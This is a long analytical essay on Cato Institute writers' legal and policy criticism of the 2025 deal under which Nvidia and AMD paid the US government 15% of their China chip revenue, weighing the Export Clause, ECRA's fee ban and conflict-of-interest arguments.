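# The Cato Institute's Criticism of the 15% Nvidia and AMD China Chip Deal

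## What was the 15% deal, and who at Cato criticized it?

The 15% deal was between the US government and two American chip designers, Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). President Donald Trump confirmed it on August 11, 2025. The companies would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling two artificial intelligence chips in China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. In return, the government would grant the licenses they legally needed to export the chips there. His administration had halted those sales four months earlier, citing national security.

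Writers at the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, criticized the deal within days, and one of them was still calling for its end in November 2026. Their arguments differed, and two of them disagreed in print about whether the deal was legal.

### Export licenses and the two chips

An export license is government permission to sell a controlled item to a given foreign buyer. Most American goods don't need one, but sellers of goods with possible military uses often have to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department office that routinely decides such applications. In *'Export control' decisions ought to be made on 'national security' grounds*, Gresser (2025) of the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, counted a little over 40,000 licenses for military-related technologies in each of fiscal 2021 and 2022, and nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023.

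The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also announce in advance how it will treat a whole class of products. An applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", but has a real chance of approval under case-by-case review if it meets the conditions. When BIS moved some stronger chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, it required sellers to show, among other things, that the exports would not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to US customers and that the Chinese purchaser screened its own customers.

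Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 are accelerators, processors that do the intensive calculations needed to train and run AI systems. The Biden administration set performance limits in 2022 and 2023 on the chips that companies could sell to China, so Nvidia and AMD designed these chips to stay under them. *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls that outcome entirely predictable. Agence France-Presse's Kua (2025), in *The semiconductors costing Nvidia, AMD dearly*, describes both chips as weaker than the companies' flagship models and meant specifically for the Chinese market.

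Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes both companies' chips, and it makes the two covered by the deal mainly in Taiwan, according to Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales*. The chips still need a US license because the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. A chip could therefore need a license without ever having been in the United States, which complicates any claim that a charge on it is a tax on American exports.

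### From the April halt to the August announcement

The administration stopped the sales in April 2025, saying it feared the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". Cato Institute staff quoted that line back at the administration four months later in a post on the institute's blog.

Windows Central's *NVIDIA and AMD will pay 15% for the right to sell* (2025) dates the reversal to July 14. Nvidia and AMD disclosed that month that Washington would let them resume sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the decision was linked to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). By Lutnick's account, the chips were already part of a trade bargain before the public heard about a 15% payment.

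Despite the promise of licenses, Nvidia was still saying in August that it had not shipped an H20 to China for months. On Wednesday, August 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House. Two days later, the Commerce Department began issuing H20 licenses. The revenue share became public on Sunday, August 10, when the *Financial Times* reported it. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) published a matching account the same day in Bloomberg's *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

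Trump confirmed the story at a news conference on Monday, August 11. He said that he had first asked for 20% of the H20's China sales and that Huang had negotiated him down to 15%. He also played down the chip's importance, calling it "obsolete". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes him recalling that he told Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something", because he was giving the company "a release". Although the arrangement was legally delicate, Trump openly described a price for permission and did not present the money as covering the cost of any service to Nvidia.

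Trump's remarks about the negotiations concerned Nvidia, and Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025) still relied on an unnamed source for AMD's identical share. White House officials then confirmed that the deal covered AMD too. Nvidia told reporters that it follows the rules the US government sets for its participation in world markets, but would not discuss the terms. AMD did not answer the first requests for comment.

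Lutnick defended the chip sales by calling the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" product and saying he wanted Chinese companies to keep relying on American technology. Trump and his allies said the US government should share in American companies' success abroad. On August 13, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal "the model and the beta test" and said he could see it spreading to other industries over time.

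In *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, Oelofse (2025) put the two companies' combined projected sales in China at more than $25 billion. If all of that had come from the two licensed chips, the government's share would have been about $3.75 billion. The Cato staff post cites a higher estimate of $7.5 billion from Louise Lucas of the *Financial Times*, who added that the real figure was probably half that. All of these estimates assumed that Chinese companies would be willing to buy the chips, but Chinese authorities were questioning companies such as Tencent and ByteDance about their purchases. China's internet regulator had also summoned Nvidia at the end of July over possible "backdoors" (hidden means of remote access) in the H20, which Nvidia denied building.

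### What the government did not publish

Outsiders knew about the deal mainly from news reports and Trump's remarks. Gresser, writing on August 13, found no official statement of the deal from the administration. Three days later, the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details, according to *Trump’s unprecedented, potentially unconstitutional deal with Nvidia and AMD, explained* (Lichtenberg, 2025). So when Cato's first critics wrote, the government had published no contract, no regulation setting the rate, and no explanation of how or when the companies would pay.

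Sources differed on whether the 15% applied to revenue or profit. *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025), on the law blog Dorf on Law, presumed that it applied to profits but conceded that the reporting had been vague. Bloomberg's source and the Associated Press both said revenue. On a chip that sells for $10,000 and costs $5,000 to make and sell, 15% of revenue is $1,500, while 15% of profit is $750. The revenue reading is much better supported, and Cato's writers shared it.

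In August 2025, nobody outside the negotiations had a document that settled exactly what the government was charging for or where the chips were shipped from. Both can affect whether a payment counts as a tax on exports, so Cato's staff wrote about "the reported agreement" and said they could not be sure whether the chips left from the United States.

### Cato's writers and their texts

Cato is a libertarian organization whose scholars generally favor free trade, low taxes and a federal government that keeps to its constitutional powers. The two parts of Cato relevant here are the Herbert A. Stiefel Center for Trade Policy Studies and the constitutional law program. Cato's writers had been criticizing Trump's tariffs and his dealings with individual companies for months before the chip deal.

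The staff blog post came first, in the week of August 11. It was a joint effort, with substantial research and writing help from Saamiya Laroia, a Cato intern. Its thesis is that the deal is legally doubtful, deepens crony capitalism and at least appears to put national security up for bid. The post is cautious in its constitutional claims. Its firmest legal claim concerns the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the law behind the chip controls, which bars BIS from charging fees in connection with license applications.

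On August 14, the libertarian magazine Reason published comments from Clark Packard, a research fellow at the Stiefel Center. Packard thought the deal was likely legal apart from a serious separation-of-powers problem, because the president was imposing a charge that only Congress could impose. This put him at odds with the many people who called the payment a plain violation of the Constitution's ban on export taxes. Packard still complained that the deal blurred the line between the public and private sectors and reflected the administration's taste for central planning.

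Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University who holds a chair in constitutional studies at Cato, disagreed with Packard almost at once. The Bulwark, a political magazine, ran his article on August 15, and Cato republished it three days later. In Cato's version, Somin names Packard and rejects his legal argument. He argues that the payment is probably an unconstitutional export tax, but that it may still escape challenge because the two companies with the clearest grounds to sue had chosen to pay. Somin discloses that he was also co-counsel for five small businesses suing over Trump's emergency tariffs, and he treats the chip payments as part of the same attempt to take the taxing power away from Congress.

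Scott Lincicome, who directs the Stiefel Center, is the Cato author who kept returning to the deal, but in August 2025 he mentioned it only in passing and made no constitutional argument about the 15%. His column late that month, which the Cato Institute also carried, was mainly about the government's new 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. He wrote that Trump had "conditioned export licenses on getting a cut of Nvidia's and AMD's sales," one of several examples he gave of the president strong-arming companies. He also warned that the government might one day withhold licenses from other firms to push them into buying from Intel.

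In *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*, a February 20 essay for Cato's magazine *Free Society*, Lincicome (2026) groups the chip payments with the government's shareholdings in private firms, because both give Washington a direct interest in how a single company fares. He stresses coercion more than illegality, writing that Nvidia agreed to pay under the threat of an export ban. He brings up the Constitution only when discussing the administration's next and larger charge on chips for China, the 25% tariff of January 2026. He explains that the administration made it an import duty to try to get around the constitutional ban on export taxes.

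Lincicome (2026) gives his fullest treatment of the deal in *The True Scandal of the Nvidia Saga*, published in Bloomberg Opinion on November 18, 2026. The press was then focused on Nvidia's ties to the Trump administration and on Huang, who had by then left the company's top job. Lincicome grants that the questions about personal connections are valid, but argues that official policy is the deeper problem, because the officials who judge whether a chip sale threatens national security should not also collect a commission on it. That objection would hold even if every official involved were honest and every court upheld the payments. He wants the government to end its revenue-sharing arrangements with both Nvidia and AMD.

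## Was the 15% payment an illegal tax on exports?

Lincicome's objection to officials collecting a commission doesn't depend on how a court would rule. Somin, Packard and the Cato staff addressed the legal question, which involved three rules: the Constitution's ban on export taxes, the principle that only Congress may tax, and ECRA's ban on license fees. The export-tax ban got most of the attention, but it is the least likely to apply because the chips probably ship from Taiwan. The other two rules apply wherever the chips ship from.

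### The Export Clause and Somin's reading of it

The Export Clause, in Article I of the Constitution, forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State." It came out of a compromise at the Constitutional Convention of 1787. The southern states did most of the exporting and feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax them for it. Judge James Ho (2022) wrote in *Trafigura Trading v. United States* that southern delegates dropped their demand for supermajority votes on commercial laws in exchange for a complete ban on export taxes. The Convention rejected James Madison's motion to allow such taxes with a two-thirds vote of each house, as well as a version of the clause that would have banned export taxes for raising revenue but permitted them for regulating trade.

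The Supreme Court has enforced the clause strictly. In 1901 it struck down a stamp tax on bills of lading, the documents that travel with a cargo, reasoning that exporters must be free "from any tax which directly burdens the exportation", even one that doesn't fall on the goods themselves. In 1915 it barred taxes on ship charters and marine insurance for exported cargo. The government asked the Court to relax the rule in *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996), a dispute over a tax on insurance premiums that did not single out exports. The Court refused, so a tax on goods in export transit is unconstitutional even if it treats exports no worse than anything else.

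In the article that the Cato Institute republished, Somin argues the point briefly. He quotes the 1901 standard and concludes that a government claim on 15% of the revenue from chip sales to China "surely qualifies" as a forbidden tax. On the precedents alone, his argument is persuasive. If a neutral tax on an exporter's insurance is too close to the act of exporting, then a percentage of the sale price, charged only when the buyer is in China, is even closer.

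Neither the companies nor the administration called the payment a tax. The Tax Policy Center suggested this was partly because an export tax appears to be unconstitutional. Avoiding the word wouldn't help much in court, because the justices judge a charge by how it works, not by its name. Erik Jensen, who teaches law at Case Western Reserve University and has researched the clause's history, told Fortune that he didn't see what else anyone could call the payment.

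### Could it be a user fee?

The clause permits user fees, which are charges for a government service the payer receives. The model is the tobacco stamp that the Supreme Court upheld in *Pace v. Burgess* (1876). Congress taxed tobacco but exempted exports, and to prevent fraud it made exporters buy a 25-cent stamp for each package. The stamp cost the same however much tobacco the package held, and the price was not excessive given what the government spent to run the exemption.

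A charge that rises with the value of the goods is much harder to defend. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), an exporter challenged a harbor charge of 0.125% of cargo value. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the government, even though the money went into a fund for maintaining harbors, which exporters use. The justices said that a fee must "fairly match" the exporter's use of the service. Cargo value is a poor measure of that use, which depends on things like the ship's size, its time in port and the dredging it requires.

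The deal's 15% rate is 120 times that harbor charge, and the government had not named any service the money would pay for. On the Tax Notes podcast episode *The Nvidia Deal and Taxing Exports*, contributing editor Robert Goulder couldn't tell who would collect the checks or where they would go.

In his *Trafigura* opinion, Ho applied the same test to a charge on exported oil. A trading company had exported about 50 million barrels of crude and paid 8 or 9 cents a barrel, more than $4 million in total, into a federal fund for oil spills. Ho asked whether the charge depended on the quantity or value of the exports, and whether it matched services that the exporter used. He compared a true user fee to a toll or a museum ticket, which gets the payer something specific in return. The fund's uses included pollution research and university grants, so he treated the charge as a tax.

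His opinion is weaker authority than the Supreme Court's. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, the U.S. Department of Justice (2022) pointed out that one of the three judges agreed only with the result and another dissented. The department disputed part of his reasoning but decided not to appeal.

A government lawyer could still try to distinguish the oil case. Nvidia and AMD get something specific for their money, permission to sell, just as the tobacco exporter got relief from a tax. The lawyer could add that the Supreme Court once upheld a 1.5% fee on awards from an international claims tribunal, so a percentage fee isn't always unlawful. But the amount would be difficult to justify. The justices refused to apply the tribunal case to exports, because it arose under a different and less demanding part of the Constitution. And it's hard to believe that reviewing a license for $1 billion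 of chips costs BIS a hundred times as much as reviewing one for $10 million.

### Packard's income-tax argument

Packard used a different argument to conclude that the payment was "likely legal." In his comments to Reason, he relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Peck & Co. v. Lowe* (1918). Peck's company bought goods in the United States and sold them abroad. In 1914 it made $30,173.66 from exporting and $12,436.24 from other sources, paid federal income tax on the total, and sued to recover the tax on its export income. The Court ruled against the company because the tax applied to a corporation's net income from all sources and reached export earnings only after the company had sold the goods, paid its expenses and settled its losses.

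Packard described the tax in *Peck* as "generally applicable", and Somin's reply relies on those words. The 15% charge applies only to two companies' sales of two chips to China. The justices upheld the income tax in *Peck* on the ground that Congress had not imposed it on export income "because of its source, or in a discriminative way". Peck's lawyers had warned them that if exporters' income was taxable at all, Congress could later set ruinous rates for exporters alone. By stressing that the tax was general, the justices left room to strike down a targeted one.

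A second difference, which Somin doesn't press, is that the tax in *Peck* fell on profit, while by most accounts the 15% falls on revenue. Suppose a company sells $100 million of chips in China and spends $50 million making and selling them. The table compares three possible charges under those numbers and two variations. All the figures are invented, including the $10,000 processing fee.

| Charge | Sales $100 million, costs $50 million | Sales $100 million, costs $95 million | Sales $200 million, costs $100 million |
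|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of revenue | $15 million | $15 million | $30 million |
| 15% of profit | $7.5 million | $750,000 | $15 million |
| Flat processing fee | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

In the first case, the revenue charge takes 30% of the company's profit. In the second, it turns a $5 million profit into a $10 million loss, whereas a charge on profit would shrink with the profit. So a revenue charge falls on the sale itself in a way the 1913 income tax did not. Of the three charges, only the flat fee resembles the tobacco stamp, because it stays the same when sales double.

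Even a charge on profit would not save Packard's argument if it applied only to two companies' profits from China. *Peck* allows an ordinary corporate income tax to cover Nvidia's Chinese earnings along with the rest of its income, but it doesn't follow that the government can add a special charge on the Chinese earnings.

A case from five years later looks closer to the chip deal. The baseball-equipment maker A. G. Spalding & Bros. challenged a tax on the sale of its goods, and the justices held that the tax could not apply to an export sale. The U.S. Supreme Court later explained in the IBM case that ownership passed just as the goods entered the course of exportation, so taxing the sale meant taxing the export. The justices have also read the clause to forbid duties imposed on goods because of their exportation. The government could try to avoid the Spalding result by collecting its 15%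 long after delivery, when the export is over, but that wouldn't change the reason for the charge.

Somin therefore has the better argument about *Peck*. But Packard was giving a magazine brief comments within days of the announcement, and he explicitly set aside the separation-of-powers problem. He also mentioned the place of manufacture, which is a much better defense than the income-tax case.

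### Does it matter that the companies agreed?

Huang negotiated the rate, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it. Some might argue that a company can't object to a tax it accepted.

Somin answers that an agreement can't make an unconstitutional tax constitutional. Otherwise, he writes, the government could demand extra taxes in return for defending someone against foreign attack or enforcing federal law against criminals. The Constitution gave the legislature the taxing power partly to prevent that kind of extortion by the executive.

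Goulder's colleague Joseph Thorndike doubted on the Tax Notes podcast that the agreement was voluntary, since a company that won't pay can't make the sale. Goulder compared the payment to a retail sales tax, which a shopper can also avoid by not buying.

Somin's examples are a little too easy. People are entitled to expect protection from crime, but nobody has a right to sell controlled chips to China. If the government may refuse the license outright, why can't it offer the license at a price? Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, gave Fortune the economic version of this point: an export ban works like an infinitely high tax, so a 15% levy is less extreme than a ban. (He also thought the deal smelled of a government shakedown.)

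The history of the clause is a better answer than Somin's examples. The delegates of 1787 let Congress regulate foreign commerce but barred it from taxing exports. They knew an export tax could be used to regulate trade, and they voted down the proposal to allow it for that purpose. So the power to forbid a sale doesn't include the power to charge for allowing it, even though the charge does less economic damage. And because the ban on export taxes was a bargain between states, it's hard to see how a single exporter could waive it by signing a deal.

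### Two claims that are easy to run together

Somin argues that under the Constitution, nobody in the federal government may tax exports, and the president may not impose any tax that Congress has not authorized.

The two objections are separate. If Congress passed a law imposing the same 15%, nobody could say that the president had acted alone, but the Export Clause objection would be as strong as before. If the Export Clause didn't cover the chips, Congress could tax their sale, but the president would still need its permission to do so.

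Somin illustrates the point about presidential power with "ship money", the naval levies that King Charles I of England collected without Parliament's consent and that helped bring on the English Civil War. Somin considers Trump worse than Charles in one respect, because Parliament could have lawfully enacted ship money, whereas no branch of the US government may tax exports. That difference exists only if the payment is a tax on exports. If it isn't, Trump, like Charles, imposed a charge that the legislature could have approved but didn't.

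Packard read the Export Clause differently, telling Reason that it stops Congress from taxing exports and that here the president was taxing them. The clause doesn't mention Congress, though the Supreme Court often describes it as a limit on congressional power. Reading it to bind only Congress would help the government very little, because the president would still have to explain where he got the power to tax, as Packard acknowledged.

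People who disagree about whether the payments violate the Export Clause mostly agree that Congress did not authorize them. Michael Dorf, a law professor, thinks the export-tax objection is probably mistaken, but he argues on Dorf on Law that the payments violate the separation of powers. He writes that the president's power to ban exports for national security reasons does not include lifting a ban so that the government can make money. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, cites a Supreme Court decision about cable television fees. It distinguished charges that cover the cost of a specific service from charges that raise general revenue, which an agency can impose only with clear authority from Congress. She treats Trump's account of his demand to Huang as evidence that he was raising revenue.

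### Chips that may never leave "any State"

The biggest gap in Somin's article is that it doesn't discuss where the chips come from, which matters because the Export Clause protects articles "exported from any State". A Cato Institute staff post published a few days earlier does discuss this. TSMC, the companies' manufacturer, has a working plant in Arizona, but reports suggested that it was making other Nvidia and AMD products there, so the H20 and MI308 more likely came from Taiwan. Cato's staff conceded that the constitutional case would be weaker if the chips went straight from Taiwan to China.

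Calling the argument "weaker" may be generous, because in the main cases the goods left from American soil: Peck bought his in various states, IBM shipped products it had made in the United States, the harbor charge applied to cargo loaded at US ports, and Trafigura's crude came from Texas, Louisiana and North Dakota. None of these cases helps a company whose product goes from one foreign country to another. Dong, who believes the deal is illegal, acknowledges that some decisions point toward the narrower reading. She adds that the Supreme Court has never squarely ruled on goods shipped from abroad, so the argument isn't hopeless.

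Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, a chip can need a U.S. export license because it was made with U.S. technology, even if it is not an article exported from a state.

The export-tax argument is the weakest part of the case against the deal unless someone shows that the H20s and MI308s passed through the United States. It is reasonable to call it unfair that the government treats a sale as an American export when it wants control and as a foreign shipment when it wants money. But export-control law and the Export Clause are worded differently, and Congress can regulate goods that the clause doesn't mention.

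### The fallback: ECRA's ban on license fees

Cato's staff anticipated this and turned to ECRA. Its key sentence, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, prohibits charging a fee "in connection with" submitting, processing or considering an application for an export license or similar permission.

This ban applies wherever a chip ships from. The same section requires the Commerce Department to set up licensing for the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of controlled items. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer takes place within a single foreign country. If Nvidia needs a license to send an H20 from Taiwan to China, the fee ban covers its application for that license. According to the Cato Institute staff post, there would be "no statutory basis" for making the companies pay, even if their chips never entered the United States.

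The staff describe the ban as a limit on BIS, but its wording is broader because it doesn't specify who charges the fee. The government therefore couldn't avoid the ban just by having the Treasury collect the money. Congress had also left the ban in place as of May 2026. The U.S. Code's *Licensing* section then included a reporting requirement from a law of August 19, 2025, eight days after Trump confirmed the deal, and still contained the subsection on fees.

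ECRA's explicit ban on fees also rebuts what might otherwise be a good argument for the president, that his power to license exports allows him to charge for the licenses. That argument would rest on a 1976 Supreme Court decision, which held that his statutory power to "adjust" imports allowed him to charge license fees, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts.

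The government might reply that 15% of revenue is too large, and too remote from the cost of paperwork, to count as a "fee" under ECRA. Dong's article gives this argument some support, because it calls the payment a fee when discussing ECRA and a tax when discussing the separation of powers. But if the payment is a tax, the president has imposed it without Congress. If it is a fee, as the government would want to call it under the Export Clause, it falls within ECRA's ban. The payment appears to be unlawful either way, and neither conclusion requires proof that a chip was ever in Arizona.

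A narrower reply is that the ban covers the submission, processing and consideration of an application, while the companies would owe their 15% later, on completed sales. But the ban applies to fees charged "in connection with" those steps, which is a broad phrase, and Trump described the payment as the price of letting Nvidia sell. The Congressional Research Service found no court decisions interpreting the ban as of March 2026, so a judge would have little guidance on whether it covers payments due after BIS has issued the license.

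## Does taking a share of sales corrupt export-control decisions?

Even if Congress made the 15% charge lawful, the policy objection about incentives would remain. BIS has to judge whether a sale is dangerous, but it is part of a government that earns money only if the sale goes ahead.

Critics of the deal tend to conflate three charges: built-in bias, where the payment sways export-control decisions even when every official is honest; favoritism, where well-connected companies get better treatment; and personal enrichment, where officials or their families profit. Lincicome raises all three in his November 2026 column, but his objection to the government's "commission" rests on built-in bias.

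### How a commission biases an honest official

According to Gresser, BIS's staff of about 600 have to estimate whether refusing a license would slow an adversary down or push it to develop its own technology, and how much the lost revenue would hurt American research. They rarely have all the information they want, so many decisions are close enough that a small additional consideration can change them.

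Suppose a company applies to sell $1 billion of chips, and officials think the sale would do slightly more harm than good, a net cost of $100 million if anyone could put a price on it. With no payment, they refuse. With a 15% share, approval brings in $150 million, and an official who counts that as a public benefit now sees a net gain of $50 million. The chips are exactly as dangerous as before, and nobody has taken a bribe. (The figures are invented, and real officials don't price security this way.)

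Lincicome says the payment biases officials toward approving sales. Gresser adds that it can also lead a government to hold back a harmless sale if the company refuses to pay. Once one company has paid, officials also have a reason to ask others for similar fees. The bias therefore favors sales that bring the government money, which may not be the safest or most useful ones.

There are two decent objections to this. One is that the government already gains from any profitable export through the corporate income tax, and nobody thinks that makes BIS corrupt. But companies owe that tax under general rules, whereas Trump negotiated the 15% as a condition of particular licenses. The other is that a licensing officer has no obvious reason to care about revenue that doesn't go to BIS. That may be true, but the H20 decision came from higher up: Commerce began issuing the licenses two days after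 Huang met Trump.

Lincicome concedes that it's hard to say whether the government's share of sales affected the license approvals or won Nvidia other special treatment, and he calls the question "(almost) beside the point". The timing of the H20 reversal is evidence against a simple exchange of licenses for money, because the administration had signaled in July that it would issue the licenses, before anyone reported a 15% payment. In *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025), semiconductor researcher Ray Wang says the government's cut looked like an add-on to a decision it had already made in trade talks with China.

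Later approvals don't show whether the revenue share corrupts export-control decisions either. According to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. Officials who cared only about revenue would presumably have approved more, but nobody knows how many they would have approved if the government received no share of sales.

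The clearest evidence is how Trump set the price. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Huang told lawmakers the president first wanted 50% of the H200 proceeds and settled for 25%. Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, testified that Trump was "casting around", asking what an extra fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent would do, according to Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*. Huang explained the commercial consequences. If both accounts are right, Trump was considering revenue while he was deciding on the sales, which is what Lincicome objects to. The accounts don't show that he would have refused the licenses without a share of the sales.

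Lincicome is right that a conflict-of-interest rule shouldn't require that proof. Outsiders can't see how an official weighed a close case, so such rules usually forbid the interest itself. For the same reason, it is impossible to say how much harm the 15% deal did.

### The "crony capitalism" cases

Supporting the charge of favoritism requires comparing how companies were treated, but the 15% deal alone offers little to compare because Nvidia and AMD got the same rate. In an August 2025 post, Cato Institute staff therefore described the deal as part of a pattern of "crony capitalism".

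Their first case was the takeover of U.S. Steel by Japan's Nippon Steel, which gave the federal government a "golden share" in June 2025 in return for Trump's approval. The share lets the president veto many business decisions, including moving the headquarters, cutting planned investments or changing the company's name. The staff also cited Trump's threat in May of a 25% tariff on iPhones made abroad, which Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, sought to avoid by announcing $600 billion of investment in the United States over four years. And in the week before the chip deal became public, the White House announced a 100% tariff on imported chips but exempted companies "building in the United States". Nvidia, Apple, GlobalFoundries, Samsung and SK Hynix secured exemptions.

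These cases are good evidence that the administration bargains with companies one at a time, but weaker evidence that it does favors for friends. Nippon Steel and Apple were under pressure, and the chip-tariff exemptions rewarded companies large enough to promise billions in investment, whatever their politics. The staff's complaint about the exemptions was that smaller firms still had to pay the tariff.

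Lincicome later added cases in which the government became a shareholder. In August, he cited a Cato tally of 31 federal equity deals in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026). By his November column, Cato had counted deals with 41 companies since June 2025, and the Commerce Department, which also oversees BIS, had seeded 27 of them.

His best example involves Intel. In August 2025, the month the government took its stake in the company, Cook visited the White House to ask for a tariff exemption, and Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Intel's factories make Apple's chips. Apple got the exemption. Ten months later Trump announced a deal between Apple and Intel, which the companies had not confirmed when Lincicome wrote. If the reports are accurate, officials used their control over Apple's tariffs to find a customer for Intel, which the government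 partly owned.

Lincicome is more careful elsewhere. He notes that Intel received a one-year waiver from a federal ban on foreign-made factory robots, but he acknowledges that other firms got waivers too and says such transactions aren't necessarily improper.

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Teter helped direct an industry lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million and, according to unnamed sources, spoke with officials several times a day. *Huang Told Congress Trump Sought a Cut of Nvidia's China Chip Sales* (Davis, 2026) gives a secondhand account from Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, who says Huang told lawmakers that the White House had solicited a $25 million donation for a ballroom, months before Nvidia got permission to sell the H200. Lobbying and donations could explain favorable treatment even if the government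 took no share of the sales.

### Personal enrichment

The Washington Post estimated from Trump's disclosures that he held between $13 million and $62 million of Nvidia stock at the end of August 2026, up from at most $1.3 million at the end of 2024. CNBC found that his accounts bought between $5 million and $25 million of Nvidia stock a week after he confirmed the 15% deal. The Dispute Index's *Trump Nvidia stock* (2026), which summarizes both investigations, adds that CNBC found no evidence in the disclosures that Trump directed the trades.

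The White House says that outside institutions manage Trump's portfolio and copy recognized stock indexes, and that neither he nor his family has any say in it (AsiaOne, *Trump bought up to $323k of Nvidia stock in September, disclosure shows*, 2026). If so, the purchase dates are weak evidence of his intentions. He would still have known from his disclosures that he owned the stock.

Lutnick used to run the investment firm Cantor Fitzgerald, and when he joined the cabinet he transferred his stake to trusts for his adult children. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), relying on press reports, wrote to his son Brandon, the firm's chairman, about its hundreds of millions of dollars in Nvidia stock. They also asked about the firm's ties to Southeast Asian data centers that use Nvidia chips and serve Chinese clients. The Commerce Department says Lutnick divested and followed his ethics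 agreement, and Cantor calls the claims inaccurate, according to The Dispute Index's *Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and Nvidia* (2026).

Even if all these reports are true, they don't support the argument about commissions. An Nvidia shareholder wants the government to approve the sales and take nothing, since any payment to the Treasury reduces what the company keeps. Owning shares is a separate motive for approval, and it would remain if the 15% deal ended. Trump himself distinguished public from private gain when he described asking Huang for 20%, saying, "For the country, for our country. I don't want it myself" (quoted in Gruber, 2025).

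### Somin's dilemma

Somin attacks the deal's security logic in the article the Cato Institute republished. If the chips endanger the United States, he argues, a 15% charge does little to help, because "the Chinese government will surely pay the extra money" for a military advantage. If they don't, he says, the administration is using an imaginary threat as a pretext for an illegal tax. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) makes a similar point, calling the choice "all-in or all-out".

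A charge could reduce the danger only if it raised the price and buyers ordered fewer chips as a result. Somin assumes that China would absorb the extra cost, while Chatham House suggests that the charge could cut into the American companies' profits. On either assumption, the same number of chips reaches China. If officials wanted to use the charge to limit supply, they would want to set it according to the harm each chip could do. According to Huang and Teter, Trump set it by asking how much the business could bear.

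The dilemma's bigger weakness is that it treats chips as either dangerous or safe. A chip can be somewhat risky, and a government can reasonably accept some risk in return for something it needs more. American Action Forum's *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China* suggests that access to Chinese rare earths could offset the added risk from H20 sales, and that the administration should weigh such tradeoffs. China supplies around 90% of the world's rare earths, and its 2025 export suspension had halted production in American and European industries. Lutnick had linked the July decision to rare earth magnets, so Somin's dilemma does not apply to that decision.

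The 15% payment is harder to justify on security grounds than a trade for magnets. Magnets relieve a shortage that affects the defense industry, so they can be weighed against the risk from the chips. Cash could in principle pay for defense too, but the administration never said it would use the money that way. The American Action Forum concludes that the payment casts doubt on the security case. It argues that officials either had overstated the danger or were willing to ignore it for leverage over companies.

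The Cato Institute's main worry is that lawmakers who think the administration uses security as a bargaining tool may dismiss its next warning, even if the threat is real. Chatham House sees the same problem abroad, where Washington has spent years persuading the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to accept costly restrictions on their own sales to China.

### The administration's defense

Trump and Lutnick had a reasonable case that the H20 was not worth banning. The American Action Forum puts its computing power at only 15% of the H100's, an Nvidia chip that Washington restricted in 2022, and Chatham House agreed that neither the H20 nor the MI308 was likely to transform Chinese AI. But Cato's staff noted that nobody had explained what became of the supercomputer threat the administration cited in April.

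Officials also argued that sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". In the August interview where he called the deal a "beta test", Bessent said he didn't want Huawei, the Chinese technology company, to build "a digital Belt and Road", an electronic version of China's foreign infrastructure program. This argument is serious because Huawei's chips already compared well with the ones Nvidia could sell in China, according to Gordon, and a ban would leave Huawei with the whole market.

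But both arguments justify only selling the chips, not charging for permission to sell them. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's products, a surcharge undermines it by making Huawei's chips cheaper by comparison or leaving Nvidia less to spend on research. The only argument for the charge itself is that the public should share in the companies' success. That's a respectable reason to tax corporate profits generally, but a tax that depends on a security decision creates the bias Lincicome describes.

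The claim that the chips were old also became harder to make as the administration licensed better ones. On November 13, 2026, Bessent complained that Commerce had delayed restricting Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. He said Trump had made it clear that "China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s", according to Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). But Trump had announced the sale of the H200, the H100's more capable successor, to China in December 2025.

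A week later, Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older chips needed no further restrictions. The administration had just moved to stop Chinese companies from using the newest chips remotely through data centers abroad. BIS said its January rule had imposed significant additional security requirements on H200 applicants. Those requirements address the security concern better than the payment does, because they apply to what the buyer might do with the chips.

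### Critics who would rather ban the sales

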